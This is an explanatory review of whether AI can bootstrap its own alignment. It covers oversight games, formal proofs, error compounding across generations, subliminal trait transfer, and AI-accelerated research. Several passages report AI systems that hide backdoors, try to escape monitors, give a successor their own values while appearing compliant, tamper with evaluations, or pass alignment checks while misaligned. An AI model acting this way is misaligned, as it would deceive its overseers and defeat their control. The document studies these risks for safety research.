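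Alignment research may be harder to break into questions that people can judge. In a safety assessment, for example, a judge might have to decide how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to the new agent. That is a smaller question than whether the agent is scheming, but experts may still disagree about it, and the whole assessment could fail if the judge gets it wrong. Existing methods generally assume that one person can give a clear, correct answer to each small question. Breaking up the task is still worthwhile if the smaller questions are easier to judge, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

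Combining the answers is another problem. Debate treats the main claim as the conclusion of a deductive argument, so one false step defeats it, but a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another. In the example of the ten studies, an AI could honestly defend each study, and the judge would still get the overall risk wrong by a factor of thousands. It would help a lot if the opposing AI raised the shared assumption, but the judge would then have to decide whether the chance of its being false was 10% or 1%. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from that number, and the debate would not have settled it.

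Leike's weaker claim depends on AI assistance making people much better reviewers, so the assistants also have to be good critics. Research agents had trouble locating cheating on HackBench, which is a discouraging sign for the claim because cheating is easier to define than a subtly mistaken inference.

Bowkis and colleagues propose several ways to find out how well such methods work on research. Most of them need a stand-in for a hard-to-supervise task, with an answer that somebody already knows:

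- Give non-experts a question that an expert can judge easily, and measure how much each oversight method improves the non-experts' answers.
- Take a research project that finished after a model's training data ends, and see whether people with that model's help reach the correct result.
- Have one team instruct an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with its own agents, tries to find them. Record which errors survive and which ways of reviewing catch the most.
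- Test agents on forecasts of related events, which shows whether they can combine correlated evidence correctly.

The exercise with hidden errors would be especially useful because it measures *b* in the earlier formula, the share of unsound work that gets through. If researchers also used the reviewers' verdicts to train the agent that hides the errors, they could measure how quickly *b* rises and so test Wentworth's objection directly. However, the results would apply only to errors the agent knew it was making, not to honest mistakes that everybody shares.

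### What a computer-checked proof can settle

Mathematics is the one field where people can already accept work from an AI that is better at it than they are. If the AI writes its proof in a formal language, a small program called a proof checker can confirm that each step follows from the ones before it. This works regardless of how the AI found the proof, whether anyone can follow it, or what the AI's goals were. The checker rejects persuasive but false proofs, which models have often produced in ordinary prose. Optimising to pass the checker is safe as long as it has no bugs, because only correct proofs pass.

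AI has become very good at writing proofs, which helps bootstrapping. Agents could prove that monitoring software records every command a model issues, or that a training program does what its specification requires. They could also settle mathematical questions in alignment theory. Since a proof takes little human time to check, people could spend more time on research that can't be checked this way.

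But a proof checker confirms only the theorem that somebody wrote down. The participant who brought up AES in the 2022 discussion therefore thought that formalising an alignment argument wouldn't help much, since people would still depend on an informal argument that the formal concepts match what they care about. Christiano was less worried. He thought that recognising a good criticism of a formal definition is easier than coming up with one, and that many of the failures in cryptography had involved fairly obvious gaps. If he is right, AI critics could search for the gaps and people could judge what they found. This is another case of the claim that evaluation is easier than generation, so anyone who doubts that claim in general will doubt it here too.

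A computer could check only part of the safety argument for Bengio's Predictor. It could confirm that the chance of training a dangerous Predictor is at most *C* × *R*, but not that *C* and *R* are small for a real system, or that the formal definition of a dangerous Predictor covers everything people should fear.

Some researchers are trying to extend mathematical reasoning to trained networks. ARC, an alignment research organisation, wants to explain a model's behaviour from its structure, without relying on samples of what it does. One of its rules is never to assume that a model makes few errors on average just because it made few on 100 random inputs. Such explanations would be valuable against a scheming model, which might behave perfectly in every sample but badly in one rare situation.

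In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds calls verification an important part of a portfolio of approaches but warns against claiming too much for it. Developers are unlikely to write explicit, provable software that outperforms machine learning at what machine learning does best, so they will still have to deal with the risks of unverified systems. Better AI mathematicians make proofs easier to produce, which weakens the old objection that verification takes too much work, but people still have to decide what to prove. For example, an AI can prove that monitoring software records every command a model issues, but somebody still has to judge whether those commands would reveal that the model is scheming.

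## Whether alignment holds from one generation to the next

Bootstrapping requires people to check each generation's research well enough to build a safe successor, with a more capable system each time. Even if each step is fairly reliable, the series as a whole can be quite unreliable.

### Why a chain can be weaker than its links

If each handover succeeds with probability *p* and the outcomes are independent, *n* handovers in a row all succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. The chance that ten in a row succeed is only about 60% when *p* is 0.95, and about 90% when *p* is 0.99.

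Real handovers aren't independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. The correct calculation multiplies the chance that the first handover succeeds by the chance that the second succeeds given that the first did, and so on. Suppose a developer uses the same alignment method throughout, and the 5% doubt is entirely about whether that method is sound. Then either every handover works or none does, and the chance of ten successes is 95%.

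On the other hand, each success might make the next one harder, because it produces a more capable system, which may be closer to the limit of what the method can handle. Any fault that gets through one round of checks is likely to be a kind that those checks miss, so it will probably get through the next round too. If the chance of success starts at 95% and drops by one percentage point with each handover, the chance that all of the first ten succeed is only about 37%.

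### Errors that grow and errors that shrink

Multiplying probabilities treats every handover as a complete success or a complete failure. In practice, a new system might be slightly better or worse aligned than the one that helped to build it, and later generations might repair some of the damage. A simple equation illustrates this:

*e*(*n* + 1) = *a* × *e*(*n*) + *b*.

Here *e*(*n*) is the degree of misalignment in generation *n*, *a* is how much of it passes to the next generation, and *b* is the new error that each round of development adds. Nobody has a scale for measuring *e*, so the numbers below are invented and show only the pattern.

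If *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.02, misalignment settles at *b* ÷ (1 − *a*), or 0.1, wherever it starts. Even if the first generation is badly misaligned, at 0.5, misalignment falls to 0.23 after five generations and continues toward 0.1. If *a* is 1.2 and *b* is still 0.02, each generation amplifies the misalignment it inherits. Misalignment that starts at 0.1 reaches about 0.4 after five generations. Starting with a perfectly aligned system only delays the problem, since misalignment passes 0.1 by the fourth generation after it.

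So over a long chain, whether *a* is above or below 1 matters more than how good the first system was. But a value below 1 doesn't guarantee safety. With *a* at 0.95 and the same fresh error, misalignment settles at 0.4, which is as bad as the growing case after five generations.

### The basin of attraction

Christiano gave the best-known reason to expect errors to shrink. In his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*, he broadly defined a corrigible AI as one that helps people find and correct their mistakes in building it, keeps them informed, leaves them in control, and makes sure that its successors do the same.

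Christiano argued that most agents prefer to build other agents that share their own preferences. If the first agent has a distorted version of what people want, the distortion will persist or get worse. A corrigible agent instead wants its successor to share its overseer's preferences. Even if it has only a rough idea of those preferences, it knows that the overseer would like that idea to become more accurate. Christiano concluded that corrigibility "marks out a broad basin of attraction towards acceptable outcomes", so a system that starts close enough to them will move closer. He compared successive generations to people walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than a balance beam, because a small stumble in a ravine does little harm. Greenblatt's "Basin of Good Deference" and Clymer's ball in a bowl are later versions of this idea.

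Christiano thought an AI could be corrigible without a detailed understanding of human values. It would mostly have to predict simple preferences, such as people wanting it to switch off when they press the off button and not wanting it to mislead them. He expected more capable systems to predict these preferences better, which would help alignment hold from one generation to the next.

Christiano also warned that an AI might accept correction only because it shares its overseer's long-term values and expects correction to serve them. A slight difference in values could then turn the two into adversaries. He granted that some small changes to a mind would tip it out of the ravine, and that an AI that learns corrigibility from training might still fail in unfamiliar situations. In the equation, *a* may be below 1 only while misalignment is fairly low. A single bad round of training could therefore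 raise a system's misalignment so far that its successors would get steadily worse.

### Why partial alignment may not carry over

Yudkowsky's objection, which Christiano quotes in the essay, is that an AI might seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then behave in extreme, unforeseen ways when it reconsiders the same principle once it is more intelligent. Christiano replied that corrigibility would influence how the AI reasons rather than being a principle it explicitly considers. That would help only if training produces stable habits of reasoning. Mythos 5 tended to reason its way to whatever conclusion let it finish a task, which is a reason to doubt that training does this.

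In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky adds that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". A basin is useful only if a later generation can correct the errors of earlier ones. If errors begin to grow just as systems become able to take over, the earlier improvement will be of little help.

Rogero argued in his October 2025 sequence *Against Muddling Through* that AI companies lack the tools to correct course partway. He also argued that progress on alignment doesn't compensate for higher capabilities because, in his view, partial alignment hardly makes a very capable AI safer.

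Even if misalignment settles at 0.1, as in the optimistic version of the equation, later generations may be unsafe, because a flaw that does no harm in a research assistant might be disastrous in a system that runs a company's entire research programme. Suppose the first generation can safely have a misalignment of 0.8, and this limit halves with each generation. A chain that stays at 0.1 would exceed the limit in the fifth generation. To stay safe, misalignment would have to keep falling as fast as the limit does.

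Christiano's view leaves room for a reply, because some errors are more dangerous than others. An AI that misunderstands people's long-term values but reliably accepts correction is safer than one with a smaller misunderstanding that it intends to protect. The main question is whether AIs remain willing to accept correction as they become more capable. Today's models provide little evidence about what happens to errors later in the chain, even though *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned".

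### Faults that testing cannot reach

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues that improvement between generations will stop before it fixes the most important faults. The essay compares developers to engineers who must build a new kind of cargo ship but can test it only on a lake. They can easily find and fix leaks there, but the ship must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. If they fix only what goes wrong on the lake, the ship will probably sink, so they also need a theory of how the sea differs from the lake.

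For an AI, the equivalent of the storm comes after it has helped with about ten large research projects. By then it has designed improvements to itself, learned to avoid its common mistakes and thought hard about why it does what it does. The essay gives some human examples of faults that only such changes would reveal:

- A person may have a desire that they never notice until they are in a position to satisfy it.
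- A habit may keep someone's behaviour acceptable to parents and teachers until they examine it and decide that they don't endorse it.
- Someone may behave well by imagining what a wiser mentor would say, and stop once they believe that they know more than the mentor.

A cooperative AI would help less than the basin picture suggests, because it would also be guessing how it might change. When developers see bad behaviour, the easiest response is to train against examples of it. That may fix the underlying fault or only teach the model to pass the test, and developers often can't tell which.

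In the comments, one reader asked why there couldn't be a middle stage, in which the AI begins to notice a problem and tells people before the problem controls its behaviour. The author accepted this was possible but thought such realisations usually happen quickly. The reader pointed out that people often keep habits long after they stop endorsing them, and that people who lose their religion often do so in stages. The author agreed that deconversion was a decent analogy, with humans as the pastor who tries to catch the doubts in time.

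The author concludes that this route to advanced AI will almost certainly fail, but the argument doesn't support that much confidence. The estimate comes from imagining faults that could escape every test, a method the author acknowledges could overstate the risk. Still, the distinction between visible and hidden faults matters because the two may follow different versions of the equation.

Suppose the first system has 0.09 of visible misalignment and 0.01 of hidden misalignment. Each generation halves the visible part, while the hidden part grows by half. After six generations, the total has risen from 0.1 to about 0.115, but developers who relied on their tests would think they were in the basin because visible misalignment has almost disappeared.

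### What happens when oversight repeats

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how often a chain of overseers would succeed. They first had language models play four games in which one side, the "Guard", tries to stop the other, the "Houdini", from getting away with something:

- In Mafia, five villagers talk and vote to find the one secret killer among them. The villagers are the Guards.
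- In Debate, the Guard is the judge and the two debaters are the Houdinis.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a flaw in a program that still passes its ordinary tests, and the Guard inspects the program.
- In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI that is trying to escape from a fictional company, and the Guard plays the company's monitor. A third model decides what happens.

The researchers used the results to give each model two Elo ratings, the kind that chess players have, one for playing Guard and one for playing Houdini. A Guard rated *G* beats a Houdini rated *H* with probability

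1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*) ÷ 400)).

They compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them, which is encouraging for oversight. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the attackers more than the defenders, mainly because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked, though these were no harder to spot.

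Engels and colleagues then modelled a chain in which a trusted Guard oversees a somewhat stronger model, which then becomes the trusted Guard for the next. Every step has to succeed, so they multiplied the probabilities. For a final model 400 points more capable than the first Guard, the best possible chain succeeded 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. With a 400-point gap, the stronger model would win about ten out of eleven votes on the leaderboard. The rates were lower for stronger final models, and even the Debate figure is close to chance, since a judge who guesses is right half the time. For comparison, Engels and colleagues note that US regulators want the risk of damage to a nuclear reactor's core to stay below one in 10,000 per year.

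These figures are not forecasts for bootstrapped alignment. The researchers tested only single games and calculated the results for multiple steps by assuming that the steps are independent. The games were simple, and the models, which are now old, were following instructions to deceive. The figures are too pessimistic if a real successor isn't trying to escape. But they are too optimistic in another respect, because a deceptive model that is caught must still be aligned before it can be a trustworthy Guard for the next round.

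### How large each step should be

The same model helps explain why small steps in capability are useful, but also why developers can't make a chain safe just by adding more of them. In a hypothetical case, a Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini, and both roles improve one point for each point of general ability. The first Guard is 800 points less capable than the final system.

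| Number of steps | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 10 | 86% | 23% |

Smaller steps make each handover safer but require more handovers, any of which can fail, so four steps are better than either one or ten. Engels and colleagues found that intermediate steps don't help when a Houdini has the advantage over an equally capable Guard.

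This calculation leaves out learning and repair, which are the main arguments for going slowly. One commenter on *Sharp Left Turn Discourse* is optimistic because capabilities seem to grow fairly smoothly. Developers can therefore learn from each generation and add what was missing to the next one's training data or to the written description of how it should behave. The commenter warns that recursive self-improvement could undermine this argument, especially without a human in the loop.

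Yudkowsky doesn't expect the steps to stay small. His example is AlphaZero, which overtook all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. A small gain on a benchmark can also come with a large change in behaviour. Sonnet 5 and the Opus 4.8 model it helped to align were only two points apart on a capability index, but two points could be enough for a model to start recognising the signs of a test. Developers would need to measure the gap in general ability and in the specific abilities a model could use to defeat their checks.

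### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A successor can also inherit faults that nobody meant to pass on. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any explicit reference to the trait and trained a student model on what was left, and the student acquired the same trait.

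Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the models' shared starting point. If a teacher and a student begin with the same weights, under certain conditions training the student on anything the teacher writes moves the student's weights toward the teacher's. The effect didn't appear between models that started from different random weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) still treats a shared starting point as necessary. If that were right, developers could prevent the problem by using a teacher from an unrelated model family.

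Later experiments suggest this protection is only partial. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared pairs of small models that differed in starting weights, training data, size or architecture, and found that traits passed between models in every case.

When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any student in the control group. Among those students, the probability of naming the animal typically increased by 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and had been trained on their data in a different order, only 19% of students showed a stronger preference than every control student, and the typical increase was less than one point, but a few of these runs had very large increases, up to 61 points.

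Tang and colleagues also tried a different kind of training, in which the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word. In this setup, teacher-student pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. The smallest model, with 160 million parameters, passed its preference to every larger model in its family, up to 2.8 billion parameters, but picked up little from any of them. This asymmetry is unwelcome for bootstrapping, which uses weaker models to help train stronger ones.

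Testing the teacher for a trait doesn't reliably show how strongly its students will acquire it. When the researchers rewrote the teacher's training documents in the first person, the teacher's preference became stronger, but its students acquired less of it. Traits may also change as they pass from teacher to student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can become more likely to show traits related to the teacher's.

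These results are far from showing that a scheming model would produce scheming successors. Tang and colleagues studied preferences for animals, trees and colours, mostly in very small models, and some of the strongest transfer between different models came after enough training to damage the student's command of language. But the effect isn't limited to harmless preferences, since other researchers have found that backdoors can pass to students in the same way, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026). More generally, Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

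### A misaligned researcher

An AI doing alignment research has more direct ways to pass on its faults. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, warn that misalignment in an automated researcher could spread to future models, particularly as fewer people check its work. So *a* might rise over time simply because people delegate more.

An AI researcher might misalign its successor on purpose. In one test question in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a model chooses how it would align its successor. The misaligned answer is to give the successor the model's own values while making it appear to follow the official specification. This is the handover that developers should fear most, though a model's answer is weak evidence of what it would do with real access to a training run.

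An AI researcher can do damage even if it has no plan for its successors. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* points out that a more reward-seeking researcher could manipulate evaluations, select its luckiest runs or tamper with the scoring. Its developers would then base the next model's training on bad evidence. Developers also use their own models to grade other models during training. Charnock and colleagues note that these graders may be biased or easy to fool, and could even help the model being trained conceal its misalignment.

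Charnock and colleagues give an example of how such faults could go undetected. Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations did not detect severe misalignment in a reward-seeking model called "Hacker-Opus". But the model was strongly inclined to take part in a simulation of the July 2026 attack, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. A misaligned model can therefore pass a developer's checks, though the example doesn't show how much of the fault a successor would inherit.

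### Checks that could reset the error

In the equation, growing errors don't have to lead to disaster if people interrupt the process. With *a* at 1.2 and misalignment starting at 0.1, misalignment reaches about 0.25 after three generations. If developers could bring it back to 0.1 every third generation, it would never exceed about 0.25. They might do this by retraining the newest system or going back to an earlier one, but they would first have to notice the drift.

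The simplest check is to compare each generation with a fixed standard as well as with its predecessor. If each model is only slightly less honest than the last, ten successive comparisons could look acceptable even though the total change is large. Developers could keep a set of tests that they never use for training or for choosing between models, and stop if the results fall below a level they set at the beginning. Worley expects any measure to lose its meaning when it is optimised, and keeping these tests separate would slow that loss.

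Developers could also try to measure *a* by planting a known, harmless fault in a research model, letting it help develop a small successor, and checking how much of the fault appears there. Repeating this with pairs of increasingly capable models would show whether the inherited share was growing. The result would apply only to faults like the planted one, and a scheming research model might pass on its own aims more carefully than it passes on a planted fault.

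Developers can also check for problems during training. A model's scheming may become more visible partway through and then less visible because the model has stopped writing down its reasoning or has learned to phrase it innocently. Charnock and colleagues recommend examining several saved versions from each run. They cite OpenAI's o3, whose remarks about being tested rose from 2% to more than 20% during one stage of training. Developers might also inspect the weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a method that uses the changes training made to a student's weights to identify traits it has picked up, without needing the training data. A method like this could catch an inherited trait that data filters had missed.

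A reset is more credible if it doesn't depend on the system that may have caused the problem. Developers could use models from a different family as auditors, and write some of the training data themselves. Charnock and colleagues want independent evaluators to work inside AI companies continuously, with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators would test current models, stress-test new alignment techniques, and ask staff whether they expect existing techniques to remain reliable over the next three, six and twelve months. Their judgement would still partly correlate with the company's, since both would draw on ideas from the same field.

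All of these checks have to improve as the models do. Bowkis and colleagues expect more capable systems to have more possible ways of being misaligned, so each generation will need tests for more properties, and those properties will be harder to detect. Even *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes one way the process could turn out well. The engineers or their AI helpers would realise that they could no longer find and fix faults well enough, and would push for a pause in development until researchers had designed systems whose beliefs and desires people could read directly.

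## Whether developers will have the time, and spend it on alignment

Developers need time to make each generation of AI safe, whether they spend it on tests, repairs or a pause. How much time they have depends partly on how fast their capabilities work advances, and automated researchers speed that up too.

### The same helper speeds up both kinds of research

As Leike conceded in 2022, an AI that can do alignment research can probably do capabilities research too. Which field gains more depends on how much of each field's work the AI can take over.

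If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, and people do the rest at their usual speed, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*).

Suppose AI works 20 times faster than people. If it does 80% of alignment work, alignment research goes 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.04), or about 4, times faster. If it does 95% of capabilities work, capabilities research goes 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.0475), or about 10, times faster. One year would then produce as much alignment research as about four years at the old rate, and as much capabilities research as about ten.

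A faster AI would make this imbalance worse. If it did its share of the work instantly, alignment research would go 5 times faster and capabilities research 20 times faster. Handing over more of the alignment work would help much more. With the original AI doing 90% of it, alignment research would go about 7 times faster.

AI agents will probably automate a smaller share of alignment research than of capabilities research, because alignment results are harder to check. People have to do more of the work themselves when they trust the agents' judgement less.

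But the formula counts only labour, and research also needs computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model of Greenblatt's in which progress on AI software is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45.

With ten times the labour and the same number of chips, capabilities research speeds up only about 3.5-fold. An alignment project that needed almost no computing power would still speed up the full fourfold, slightly more than capabilities research. But the alignment research that needs the fewest chips is mostly conceptual, which is also the hardest for people to check and therefore to hand over. Experimental alignment research needs chips too. If the same equation holds for it, four times the labour speeds it up only about 2.1-fold, and it falls behind capabilities research again unless the developer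 gives it more computing power.

### How fast capabilities research is going

The best outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. The team concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

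The main evidence is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. That might mean that Anthropic's earlier progress was faster than its scores showed, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

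*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR guessed AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR confidently ruled out growth in the computing power used for training as the explanation. It also found no bottleneck holding back further progress, though AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself.

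Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

The assessment asked how fast capabilities were growing and how much of that was due to AI, so it gives no figure for alignment research. It does allow a rough guess at how much help researchers are getting. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must have sped up researchers' labour far more than twofold for capabilities to advance twice as fast:

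1. Capabilities depend on better algorithms and on more training compute. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If the two matter about equally and the supply of chips grows as before, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.
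3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's very uncertain estimate for today is about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold from internal models. If alignment researchers got even half of Cotra's tenfold gain, and their work depended less on chips, they could keep up with a doubling in capabilities. This supports bootstrapping, but it assumes that the gain carries over to judging evidence and choosing research directions, where the agents have been least tested.

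Tadepalli thinks METR attributes too much of the acceleration to AI. A company whose researchers suddenly become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more chips for experiments, and counting those chips brings AI's share below half. On this view, the labour gain is smaller than Cotra estimates, and limits on research computing would slow capabilities more effectively.

The two accounts also differ on how much time remains. Cotra warns that if the acceleration feeds on itself, extending the trend implies superintelligence within a year. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that full automation of AI research now looks much closer, but is less sure that progress will then keep accelerating. A doubling without a shortage of chips refutes the strongest claims that computing power is a bottleneck, but not the more plausible claim that the shortage comes later.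 A later shortage would help bootstrappers, provided they had reserved chips for alignment.

### Anthropic's own alarm

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold for AI-accelerated research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company meets it if it observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two. AI also has to be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend has to seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. A single model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost would also meet the threshold.

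On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Its assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, published a day earlier, had found that the model alone probably did not meet the threshold.

Counting expectations is sensible, because a benchmark records research that has already happened. Anthropic acknowledged in a filing on 2 November that it had in the past recognised a significant acceleration only afterwards. In August it had put the speed-up below twofold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private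 version of Anthropic's report, though most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed. These estimates are too imprecise to distinguish a factor of 1.97 from 2, and a plan that depends on slowing down at the right moment needs a better measure.

Meeting the threshold does not stop the research either. Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development, use AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by staff and models, and carry out systematic alignment assessments. Its policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

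### Whether companies would use the helper for alignment

An AI that is excellent at alignment research helps only if its developer assigns it to that research. Michael Dickens, who objected to bootstrapping as an untried method, also doubts that companies will carry it out. They already employ plenty of human researchers, most of whom work on capabilities, and he sees no reason why companies would assign human-level AIs differently.

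A company might answer that today's models are far from dangerous, and that its priorities will change once they are close. Dickens would believe this more readily if companies were already putting safety first. He also expects that when the first company builds a human-level AI, the second will be a few months behind at most, so the leader will still have competition as an excuse to keep working on capabilities.

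A reader replied that companies may not need to change their priorities. A company that spends 5% of its resources on alignment now, and still spends 5% once it has human-level AI, will have a far more powerful alignment workforce just when alignment gets harder. Alignment and capabilities research could speed up together, and shortages of computing power might hold back capabilities more than alignment. The reader agreed, however, that more resources for alignment would keep improving the odds, and that a pause of a few years at roughly human level would help enormously.

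The invented figures above show how alignment might fall behind if its share of resources stays constant. When alignment received 5% of every resource, experimental alignment research sped up 2.1-fold while capabilities sped up 3.5-fold. To make the two speed up equally, the company would have to raise alignment's share of its research chips from 5% to about 14%, which it could do if it wanted to. Nobody knows whether equal speed-ups would be enough, since that depends on how much harder alignment becomes with each generation of AI.

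Raymond Arnold's 2023 post *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* is about companies whose leaders want to bootstrap alignment carefully. Careful work is slow and annoying, and employees who don't believe in the danger will find ways around the procedures. The signs that it is time to stop may be subtle. When a manager halts research, hundreds of capabilities researchers need something else to do, and they may worry about their jobs and press for a restart. Those who disagree with the halt can resign and do the same research for a competitor. Arnold concludes that a company has to prepare its staff for a halt long before it needs one.

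The commercial pressure has since grown. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) read Anthropic's October filing for its stock-market listing as making recursive self-improvement its core business plan and warning that it would lose to rivals if it didn't achieve this. He also concluded that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. Within five weeks, Anthropic had unilaterally delayed a training run, so that conclusion was at least too strong.

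### The fifth that OpenAI promised

In 2023, OpenAI pledged to give its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. This has been the only large public test of whether a company would set aside resources for bootstrapping. In May 2024, less than a year into the four-year programme, Sutskever and Leike left the company, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

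Leike wrote publicly that his team had been struggling to get computing power, and that safety had become a lower priority than products. Later that month *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never provided the promised 20% share and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. There was also no agreed way to calculate that share, so it was hard to show that the company had broken its promise.

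The commitment would have shrunk as a share of total computing power in any case, because it covered a fixed amount and AI companies' supply grows very quickly. For illustration, if a company's supply triples every year, an amount that was a fifth of the total in the first year is less than 1% three years later. A bootstrapping team needs computing power to run the AIs that do its work.

The episode supports Dickens, though it is only one case and happened before AI could do much alignment research. A company might be more willing to give chips to automated researchers that produce usable results for a few dollars an hour than to a team with a four-year plan. But it might instead prefer to use the chips to serve customers.

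### A six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed rules for the whole industry and described what the company would do without waiting for them. He still thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but he now believes developers need to slow down.

Anthropic decided that its alignment and security weren't good enough for training the next generation of models, so it delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls the delay very substantial, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He adds that no safety incident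 prompted it.

Readers disagreed about how much Anthropic was giving up. One wondered whether it had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause announced so publicly. A third pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. That move is the kind of evidence Dickens asked for, though one would need the numbers to know how far it answers him.

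Forecasters at the AI Futures Project put the delay into their model of AI progress. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic stops one training run but continues the rest of its research. Staff can spend the six weeks finding better algorithms, and the January run can use whatever they find. Continuing the research also keeps staff from becoming idle and anxious, as Arnold worried they would.

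The estimate doesn't measure how much safer the next model will be. Six weeks of work on alignment and security before training could matter a great deal for that model, even if it barely delays the dangerous ones. But bootstrapping as a whole depends on the total time before AIs become too dangerous for existing methods, and the delay adds two or three days to that.

### Making new models wait

Amodei's other measure directly affects the feedback loop. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. He suggests that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first.

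Lifland's group expects these waits to do more than the training delay, provided that developers keep them up throughout the period of rapid progress:

| Wait before each new model can improve its successors | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

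These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. The second row generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

During the wait, Amodei's proposal would bar a new model from improving the capabilities of later ones but leave it free to do alignment research, an advantage for bootstrapping that the forecasts leave out. If a company produced a better model every two months, a 14-day wait would give alignment researchers sole use of the best one for almost a quarter of the time. This is one of the few proposals that would change the relative speed of alignment and capabilities research instead of slowing both. But developers will have had the least time to check their newest model, so they would have to start it on tasks where sabotage or bad judgement could do little harm. Someone would also have to decide which experiments count as alignment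 research, since a method that makes a model more reliable can also make it more capable.

Lifland welcomes the waits but thinks they are much too short. His group thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, even with AI speeding up the safety research. The United States doesn't have a lead of many years over China, so a slowdown that long would require an international agreement. Amodei's strategy behind the measures is for Anthropic to lead the industry so that rivals copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this also draws rivals into a race to superintelligence, which is a bad trade if even the best safety practices are inadequate.

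### What the published plans would stop for

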